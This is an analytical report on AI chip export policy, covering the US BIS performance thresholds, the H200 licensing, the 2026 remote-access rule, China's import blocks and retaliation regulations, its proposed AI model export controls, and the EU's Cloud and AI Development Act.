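### How BIS decides which chips are too powerful

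The first chip controls, of October 7, 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. Both versions depend on a measure of speed that BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length makes the two speeds comparable. If the results differ between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest. BIS ignores the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, which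 skip zeros.

The 2022 rule covered chips with a score of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Nvidia's A100 was just above that at 312 trillion. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which had slower connections but kept most or all of the calculating speed. The H800's score was more than three times the threshold, but it was legal to sell because its connections ran below 600 gigabytes per second.

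Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how BIS dropped connection speed as a criterion in October 2023 and introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density measure, a manufacturer could divide a powerful design into several small chips, each below the TPP threshold, and let the customer connect them.

Mondaq's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related To Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* lists the two tiers of thresholds. The table applies them to two Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's published speeds and a chip area of 814 square millimetres.

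| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 148 | 989 |
| TPP | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Upper tier: TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with density of 5.92 | Below | Above |
| Lower tier: TPP of 2,400 with density of 1.6, or 1,600 with density of 3.2 | Below | Already in the upper tier |

The H20 falls below the lower tier by 32 points of TPP and 0.3 of density, and Nvidia clearly designed it around the rule. The chip has less than a sixth of the H200's calculating speed, but its memory is faster than the original H100's. Fast memory is particularly useful for running finished models, and a threshold for calculating speed doesn't measure it.

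In April 2025 the government separately informed Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and in July it agreed to grant licences. The published thresholds did not change either time, so someone reading only the regulations would have concluded that Nvidia could sell the chip freely throughout.

The October 2023 rule was also meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. It extended licence requirements to 43 countries and covered companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operate. In May 2026, BIS restated the requirement for these companies in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), apparently because exporters needed a reminder.

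### The worldwide licensing rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration went much further with a rule commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips to any country. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to the rationing system the Allies used in the First World War.

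The rule created three groups of countries. The United States and 18 partners had nearly unrestricted access, and arms-embargoed countries had none. Each remaining country had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders didn't need a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

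India and Poland were in the middle group. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 partners, so a single European market for data centres would have had two levels of access to chips.

Companies in the middle group could escape the cap by becoming approved operators, which meant accepting American conditions on security and on their dealings with embargoed countries. One approved company could obtain more than six times as much computing power as the cap allowed its whole country. American cloud companies could also get approval to build abroad if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries. Besides keeping chips from China, the rule would have given Washington a say in where the rest of the world built its data centres.

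Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Shortly before that date, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The older controls on China stayed in place, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US law, since the foreign direct product rule might cover their production. Formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule took another 18 months, during which its worldwide system remained in the regulations but was not enforced.

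### Licences for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned this into a rule the following month. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,824 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 doesn't, because its TPP is about 36,000.

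Under the licence conditions in the Federal Register, total shipments of a chip such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The cap therefore stops growing once American customers have moved on to newer models. The exporter must also show that Chinese orders won't take factory capacity away from American ones, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

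Every shipment must also pass independent testing in the United States before it goes to China. The testing is a security check, but it also allows the government to collect its 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax imports, and chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing. A January 2026 proclamation in the Federal Register (2026) justified new import measures on the ground that the United States depends too heavily on foreign semiconductors. Yet the resulting 25% duty, which covers a narrow range of chips including the H200, exempts chips that go into American data centres and applies to chips that will be re-exported.

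BIS approved the export of nearly 900,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data that the House of Representatives released in November 2026. Case-by-case review can therefore allow exports on this scale, but the licences don't prove that the sales took place, and China has refused H200 imports.

BIS was less willing to approve chips for Chinese data centres abroad. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned all the applications without action. Such applications have been neither granted nor refused, so a count of denials would leave out these 1.12 million chips, which is more than BIS approved in those six months.

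### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also rent chips. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore legally use one in Malaysia.

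BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of this route. BIS filed the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the administration now does. According to the BIS (2026) announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it.

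An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which score 15,824 each. That many chips would take about four and a half months to train the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. A Chinese start-up could still do useful research below the limit, but nobody could train a frontier model in a reasonable time with so few chips. Data centres that pool their resources count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings.

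The rule classifies customers by their headquarters and ultimate parent, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. It also covers access through intermediaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that BIS intends the rule to cover a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If a data centre operator won't or can't disclose who owns its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. Data centres in the United States fall outside the rule, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

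**Chips already installed.** If a data centre starts to provide restricted access after receiving its chips, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that BIS guidance of December 1 gave the deadline as February 17, 2027. BIS will review licence applications case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that it hasn't stated what factors it will consider.

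**Recommender systems.** Access doesn't count if the customer uses it only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate content don't qualify. This exemption could be very large. The operator of the two biggest data centres in Johor, the hub of Malaysia's data-centre industry, earns 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance recommends videos and also trains advanced models, and the same chips can do both. Chris McGuire, an export-control specialist quoted by ChinaTalk, warned that a broad reading would create an enormous loophole.

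Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence whatever the chips' use, because BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from there. Holland & Knight says the requirement also covers the United Arab Emirates, except for deals among preapproved companies. In the first five countries, companies with American headquarters or an American parent don't need a licence if the supplier reports each month, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. India, which would have had a national cap under the Diffusion Rule, isn't among the newly restricted countries.

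**Foundries.** A Chinese company can also design its own chip and have it made abroad. Since January 2025, factories and packaging companies have had to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS (2026), an April notice, lists the three original ways to show this: through an approved designer, an approved packaging company or an "authorised" designer. The November rule removes or narrows these options for designers with a location or parent company in China, some other restricted countries or the five newly restricted ones, so these designers now generally need approval themselves. The rule also affects friendly countries such as Israel, whose designers can't qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption if they lack separate approval.

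WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal power to do all of this. The rule formally regulates the hardware, but its purpose is to control a service that BIS had said was outside its jurisdiction. BIS supported a bill to give it that power, but Congress hasn't passed it. The requirement that existing operators get a licence is particularly unclear, because the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about earlier data-centre deals "contestable". BIS now says that exporters already needed a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

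### Who enforces the rules

A regulation shows what officials may do, but not how often they inspect warehouses or whether they ever refuse a well-connected applicant. The Diffusion Rule was law for months but had no effect on trade. The November rule could also have little effect if BIS grants most licences or accepts every claim that a cluster is used only to recommend videos.

BIS had only eight export-control officers posted abroad in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. It should have 20 by the end of 2026, and could have 65 a year later if Congress approves the president's budget request. One officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia, though BIS is adding others in Malaysia and Thailand. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year under the new rule, and that its processing times had already risen sharply.

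Companies can deceive inspectors. In December 2025 an officer went to a Southeast Asian warehouse to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China and displayed dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones. Remote access is harder to check, because a chip rented to a Chinese laboratory looks the same as one rented to a bank. Inspectors will have to rely mostly on the operator's records of its customers.

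BIS has leverage over honest operators, who need more Nvidia chips and fear being added to the Entity List. Some Southeast Asian companies had already written contracts that let them drop Chinese customers if US rules changed. BIS has less leverage over small companies whose only customers are Chinese. Industry officials told the Wall Street Journal that some of these companies might find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China.

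ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule now that Jensen Huang is back as Nvidia's chief executive. He resigned in November 2026, amid reports about a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, and returned less than two weeks later with Trump's support. Chris Miller told the Wall Street Journal that he thought even "half-hearted enforcement" would make a large difference.

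Two bills would strengthen BIS's position. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over rented computing power. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it hasn't become law. The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms in the chips themselves, such as a way to verify their location, which could partly make up for BIS's shortage of inspectors. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the act and calls such mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible (SIA, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass a bill by January 3, 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

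### Whether to deny chips or sell them

Supporters of denial include Anthropic, ChinaTalk's writers and many members of Congress from both parties. Their argument starts from China's shortage of chip manufacturing capacity. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an Nvidia chip sold to China adds to the country's supply instead of replacing a Huawei chip. Chinese developers can use it to train a larger model or serve more customers. Supporters of denial argue that some of those models will help China's armed forces and intelligence services, and that selling chips gives China the one input in which the United States has a large and lasting lead.

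Huang and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, have argued for selling chips to China. In July 2025 Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough chips, though never the best ones, to make its developers dependent on American technology. Huang argues that developers who can't get Nvidia chips will learn to program Huawei's, and that Nvidia's CUDA software could then lose its place as the standard, first in China and then in countries that buy from China. Nvidia would also lose revenue that pays for research. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, but Farrell and Newman, who don't, also expect the targets of a cut-off to build substitutes.

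The two sides disagree mainly about what China would do if it could buy freely. The case for selling depends on Chinese companies staying with Nvidia and Beijing letting them. Beijing's refusal of the H200 is strong evidence that it would not let them. China wants its own chips whether or not Washington sells, so sales would probably slow the move to Huawei by less than Huang suggests.

Chan told Lin that the gap between Chinese and American models would probably widen in the near term, but that China's industry could become less vulnerable to American restrictions over time. Someone who expects the next three years of AI to be decisive will accept this long-term drawback of the restrictions more readily than someone who expects adoption to take fifteen years.

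Current policy doesn't follow either argument consistently. It allows licences for exporting H200s to China, where Washington can't get them back, and since November it has required licences for renting the same chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers. A government that wanted to keep China dependent would have reason to prefer the rentals, because an operator in Malaysia can end a customer's access in a day.

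## What China's plans and regulations do

The Chinese government decides which American chips Chinese companies may import, even when the United States has approved their sale. Through 2026 it kept most of the Nvidia H200 chips licensed by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from entering mainland China. It also gave itself new powers to punish foreign companies that obey American restrictions, and it proposed export licences for China's own best AI models. These decisions build on more than ten years of plans to make China less dependent on foreign technology.

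### Plans, funds and quotas

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, traces two features of current policy to this plan: the use of AI throughout the economy and support for open-source software.

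The AI Plus initiative of August 2025 made adoption the main goal. It aims for over 70% penetration of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. These targets are easier to meet than they look, because a phone with a built-in assistant could count as adoption just as a redesigned factory does. Some provinces have also offered subsidies that would cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and governments pay part of what users spend on models.

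In 2014, according to Chan, China set out to lead every major segment of the semiconductor industry by 2030. It set up a national chip fund the same year. The fund's third phase, registered in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. Its shareholders include the finance ministry and the six largest state-owned banks. The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls, especially on semiconductors. Embodied AI is one of the main targets of a separate $138 billion venture capital fund.

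The government also creates demand for Chinese chips. In 2024 Shanghai set a goal for them to make up more than half of the computing chips in its AI data centres by 2025, and publicly owned data centres elsewhere later received similar quotas. In November 2025 Reuters reported a stricter instruction that new data centres with any state funding use only Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. But these quotas don't cover the biggest buyers of AI chips, which are private internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

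### Why Beijing blocked the H200

Import approvals let Beijing influence the private companies too. In April 2026, four months after President Trump allowed H200 sales, Lutnick told a Senate hearing that Chinese companies had not bought any. He said Beijing was trying to keep their investment in domestic industry, according to The Straits Times' *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit*.

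Beijing then relaxed the block slightly. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

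Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related licensed products to Chinese customers in the quarter to October 25, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). But sales to Chinese customers don't show that the chips entered mainland China. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these products to China, but didn't explain why.

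An H200 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950PR, so the H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong have more computing power than all 750,000 Ascends that Huawei expects to make in 2026. Huawei could probably sell its chips this year even if Beijing admitted every H200, because demand exceeds supply. The protection matters more for later years, because a factory that takes years to pay for itself is a safer investment if it can't suddenly lose customers to imports. Developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips also have to make their software work on Huawei's or Cambricon's, which makes those chips more useful to later buyers. DeepSeek released its first model optimised for Huawei hardware in April 2026.

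The limited approvals fit this explanation. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy some H200s for training but should give Chinese chips priority for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Nvidia's chips are harder to replace in training, while demand for inference grows with every new user. Beijing was therefore letting in foreign chips where its own were weakest and reserving a large, growing market for Huawei and Cambricon.

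Beijing also had reason to doubt that American supplies would last. A company that had planned its data centres around the H20 would have had to change its plans twice in 2025, when Washington stopped sales and then agreed to resume them.

This policy raises costs for Chinese AI developers. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow. Analysts quoted by Global Times (2026), a state-run newspaper, said that a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the move to domestic chips. That is plausible for inference, but the prices and orders show that companies would still buy Nvidia's products if they could.

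### The April 2026 regulations

In April 2026, the State Council published two regulations to respond to restrictions imposed abroad. Order 834 covers the security of industrial and supply chains. Order 835 covers foreign laws that China considers unlawfully extraterritorial, which arguably include the US foreign direct product rule. Both orders took effect immediately, according to Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026).

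The text of Order 834, translated in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (2026), treats governments and companies separately.

Article 14 applies when a foreign state or international organisation breaks international law and accepted standards of conduct between states by imposing "discriminatory prohibitions, restrictions, or other similar measures" on China. It also applies when they carry out or assist actions that harm China's supply chains. Ministries may open a security investigation, and the State Council may then restrict imports, exports and trade in services or charge special fees. Ministries can also put the people and organisations responsible on a countermeasure list, which can lead to visa bans and frozen assets under an earlier law.

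Article 15 applies when a foreign company breaks "normal market transaction principles", interrupts normal dealings with Chinese customers or discriminates against them, and this causes or threatens substantial harm to China's supply-chain security. The State Council may ban the company from trading with or investing in China, and may forbid Chinese organisations to deal with it. These measures can extend to other organisations the company controls.

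The regulation's 18 articles don't define "discriminatory" or "normal market transaction principles", so officials have wide discretion. A US rule that singles out Chinese buyers of AI chips is an obvious candidate for Article 14. A supplier that obeys the rule and cancels a Chinese order could come under Article 15. Zhong Lun's lawyers can't rule out that officials would treat moving a production line from China to Southeast Asia as an interruption of normal transactions. Even asking Chinese suppliers where their materials come from is risky if it breaks other Chinese laws on gathering information, although European and American laws may require such checks.

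Much of this builds on existing powers. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) lists earlier measures, including rules from January 2021 that let the government forbid compliance with certain foreign laws. In February 2025, the Commerce Ministry put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, on its "unreliable entity" list for allegedly discriminating against products from Xinjiang. In October 2025, China responded to American port charges with an investigation and its own fees on US-linked ships. Squire Patton Boggs' *State Council Order No. 834 and Its Implications* (2026) treats this response as a notable precedent. Order 834 gives such responses a common legal basis.

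Officials have started to use the new framework. In June 2026 the Commerce Ministry issued procedures for supply-chain investigations, according to that month's bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. In August the Justice Ministry used Order 835 against the EU. According to the centre's August bulletin, the ministry ruled that the European Commission had exceeded its jurisdiction by seeking information for a subsidy investigation into JD.com, a Chinese retailer.

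The regulations threaten some companies more credibly than others. A clothing brand needs Chinese factories and shoppers, and China can easily do without the brand. But banning ASML would cut Chinese chipmakers off from the lithography machines they can still buy. Hu Xinyue, an analyst in Singapore interviewed by The Straits Times, expected Beijing to use its powers mostly for defence and to keep its strongest measures, such as limits on rare earths, as bargaining chips.

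### Open-weight models and the two loops

China's leading developers have openly released many of the models that Beijing might now want to protect. According to Epoch AI data cited by Luong, the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. Luong argues that openness strengthens China through two feedback loops.

In the first loop, which is digital, a developer publishes a model's weights, and other companies download them, adapt the model to their own needs and publish the results. Rival laboratories can build on these improvements without paying to train a model from scratch. DeepSeek, for example, trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen to reason more like its own R1 model. By the end of 2025, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

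The second loop operates in factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer adapts a small open model to a particular task, such as spotting faulty parts. The system produces data that isn't available on the internet, the data improve the model, and the manufacturer can then use it for harder tasks. Small models connect the two loops because open developers supply them cheaply and they run on modest hardware. American chip controls restrict this kind of AI much less than they restrict the training of frontier models.

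The evidence is much better for the first loop than for the second. Chinese models overtook American ones in total Hugging Face downloads in August 2025, although a download doesn't show that anyone uses the model. For the second loop, Luong mostly describes conditions that should help, such as China's large manufacturing base and its 5G networks. The main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI quality inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. The saving is useful but small, and the example doesn't show that the factory's data improved anyone else's model.

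Open weights may interrupt the second loop. A factory that runs Qwen on its own computers doesn't need to send its data to Alibaba, and it may prefer to keep that data from competitors. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, described China's high-quality data in 2025 as "fragmented and scattered". The government is trying to fix this with public data platforms and accounting rules that let companies list data as assets. But if companies don't share their data, China will have many factories with slightly better inspection systems rather than a national lead that compounds.

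Companies also have simpler reasons to publish their weights. A developer without enough chips to serve millions of users can let them run the model on their own hardware. The largest American cloud companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025. Luong's main estimate for their Chinese counterparts is less than $40 billion, though another puts it at $98 billion. Luong calls it an open question whether China prefers openness or has adopted it out of necessity. Publishing weights also builds a developer's reputation abroad and may win over customers who wouldn't pay for an unfamiliar Chinese service. But the developer gives up revenue, and Chan notes that closed American companies earn far more from their models.

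The timing suggests that the government and the companies have different motives. State support for open source goes back to 2017, before the American chip controls, so the shortage of chips can't fully explain government policy. The argument that necessity drives openness is stronger for companies, because those that published models out of principle would continue as they became more successful. Instead, Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed, and Anthropic has observed that Chinese laboratories are keeping more of their best models private. Openness will probably remain common for small models, which attract developers, and become less reliable for the most capable ones.

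### Proposed limits on exporting models

The Chinese government has begun to consider its own limits on overseas access to the country's top AI models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that officials had discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that American models such as Mythos had made officials more concerned about keeping advanced AI under control.

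On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. They would ban the export of six and require licences for 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, a Chinese law firm's analysis. The ban would cover certain tools for generating malicious code and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data. Licences would be necessary for the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if it meets any one of three conditions:

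- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations of compute
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in overall performance, usage, safety or another listed measure

The parameter threshold matters most for now. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no released Chinese model above the compute threshold but four above the parameter threshold, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The difference arises because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed to train them. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 60 billion for each token, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × (6 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or roughly 10²⁵ operations. The model reaches the parameter threshold with about a tenth of the compute set by the compute threshold.

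The Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters, reproduced in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, show that how a model is treated would depend on how it reaches foreign users.

| How foreigners get a model that needs a licence | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an online service, website or app run by the Chinese company | No technology export licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
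| Through a new open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Through other local installation abroad | Export licence |

The proposal would therefore do little to stop foreigners from using Chinese AI. It would mainly give the government a say over who receives the underlying technology. The American order in June 2026 did nearly the reverse, cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's closed services.

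The draft is still not law. Public comments closed on November 15, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described it as a proposal on December 3. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since October 16. ChinaTalk found no earlier case of the government introducing such a requirement together with a draft list. Registration also applies when a foreign owner takes control of the technology. Chinese authorities had already used an investment review to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

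So far the registration system hasn't stopped open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, published models and licensed them abroad within a week, according to a state broadcaster's social media account quoted by IT之家. The licence is automatic, but officials could later make it harder to get. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, points to the uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek and Alibaba models. These businesses can keep the versions they have already downloaded, but they can't be sure of getting the next ones.

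The ministry says the proposal is meant to ensure safety and keep AI under human control. That fits the ban on malicious-code tools, but it explains less about the controls on chip designs, computing clusters and solar technologies in the same proposal. ChinaTalk says that in recent years the list has mostly covered fields in which China's dominance gives it leverage, such as rare-earth processing and battery materials. Beijing has already gone further with robots. From December 29, exporters will need licences for certain robots, their joints and the software used to train them, according to UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026).

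### How well the plans predict conduct

As its 2014 chip goals and 2017 AI plan indicated, China has spent heavily on semiconductors, supported open-source AI and pushed for the use of AI in factories. The deadlines in these plans are a less reliable guide, since China is still far from leading every segment of the chip industry. Chan reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but that commercial use is probably years away.

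The plans were also a poor guide to the most important decisions of 2026. A general commitment to self-reliance is compatible with banning the H200, allowing each company 10,000 of them, or buying as many as possible while they are available. Beijing chose among these options through private instructions and individual approvals, and changed its position within months. Order 834 likewise sets out how China could retaliate without committing it to do so.

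Plans can also go wrong because local officials may find it easier to build what a plan rewards than to find a use for it. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered cheap electricity to attract data centres, but Luong cites a 2025 report that centres there were using only 20–30% of their capacity.

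## How the EU and India try to turn large markets into capacity

The European Union and India own few frontier models and little computing power, and both hope to use their large markets to get more. The European Commission wants public authorities to buy cloud services that foreign governments can't switch off, and it expects new data centres to create demand for European chips. India offers foreign companies cheap sites and a long tax holiday, and subsidises computing time for its own start-ups and researchers. So far the EU has drafted detailed laws with little new funding, while India has attracted a great deal of money for data centres that will mostly serve customers abroad.

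### The EU's sovereignty package

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package. Computer Weekly's *EU unveils full-stack sovereignty package to build Euro tech muscle* describes four main parts: the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), a second Chips Act, a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for using AI in the energy system. Only the two acts would be binding laws. They deal with who supplies the EU's technology, which the AI Act doesn't regulate.

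European cloud providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Commission also considers the EU short of data centres. It aims to triple their capacity in five to seven years, which would require growth of 17–25% a year.

To speed up construction, every member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone". The state would carry out the planning and environmental assessments for the whole zone in advance and issue a general permit. Developers would need further permits only for anything the general permit doesn't cover, and authorities would have at most 12 months to decide on a complete application.

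These provisions don't limit who may build. Digital Magazin's *Cloud* reports the European Pirate Party's warning that the provisions could strengthen large American companies. That seems likely, since those companies have the most money to spend on data centres. The EU could therefore triple its capacity and still depend on them as much as before.

To address that dependence, the second half of the act would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels" according to how well they are protected from foreign governments and owners. The table summarises the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The shares in the last column are the Commission's expectations as Digital Magazin reports them, except the level 4 share, which is the remainder.

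| Level | Main requirements | Can a non-EU company or state control the provider? | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU; equipment and data there unless the customer asks otherwise; provider assesses itself | Yes | 70% |
| 2 | Staff and technical support also in the EU; independent audit; plan for replacing foreign software | Yes, with safeguards against foreign access and interference | 20% |
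| 3 | Staff are EU citizens | Only if the Commission has approved the country | 9% |
| 4 | No foreign control over the software; highest cybersecurity certificate | No | About 1% |

If these expectations are right, about 90% of government data would remain open to American-controlled companies. Chinese-controlled companies would have more trouble. Even at level 1, a foreign-controlled provider must show that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021.

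Level 2 requires a provider to show that its foreign parent can't make it apply foreign sanctions, unless EU or national law recognises them. A provider with an American parent may be unable to guarantee this, because the parent has to obey American law. Even the bank messaging service SWIFT, which had no American parent, gave in to American pressure over Iran in 2018.

At level 3, the Commission could approve only countries with no measures that could force a provider to interrupt its service or withhold its latest technology. On a literal reading, the United States would fail. Mondaq points out that nine days after the Commission published the package, a leading American model was suddenly suspended, when Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most capable models. But the Commission would decide each case itself, and European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development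 act* (2026) notes that the US government has already increased its pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules.

The four levels also leave out hardware. The annexes cover software and explicitly exclude physical equipment, so a European company could qualify for level 4 with a data centre full of Nvidia chips, even though the US Bureau of Industry and Security could stop it from buying more.

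### What public bodies would have to buy

Within a year of the act taking effect, each member state would identify the public activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as defence, justice, energy and health. It would assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4. If an activity needed a different cloud service, the authority would have up to 12 months to move. Other public bodies would need only level 1. The Commission could overrule an assessment it considered inadequate.

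An authority could ignore the levels if no recognised service met its needs, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would bring "disproportionate cost". *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a commentary by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, points out that the proposal doesn't define that term. A ministry that wanted to keep its American provider would probably try the cost exemption first.

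When authorities buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would also have to give bidders credit for using European chips, software or research, though this credit may not decide who wins the contract. Member states would aim to award at least a quarter of this procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies.

*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) concludes that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European suppliers grow. The proposed act describes dependence on foreign suppliers as a sovereignty problem but treats it as an information security problem, so a public body has to show a risk to public order to justify each move away from a foreign supplier. The Commission itself expects 70% of government data to need only level 1, which supports this criticism.

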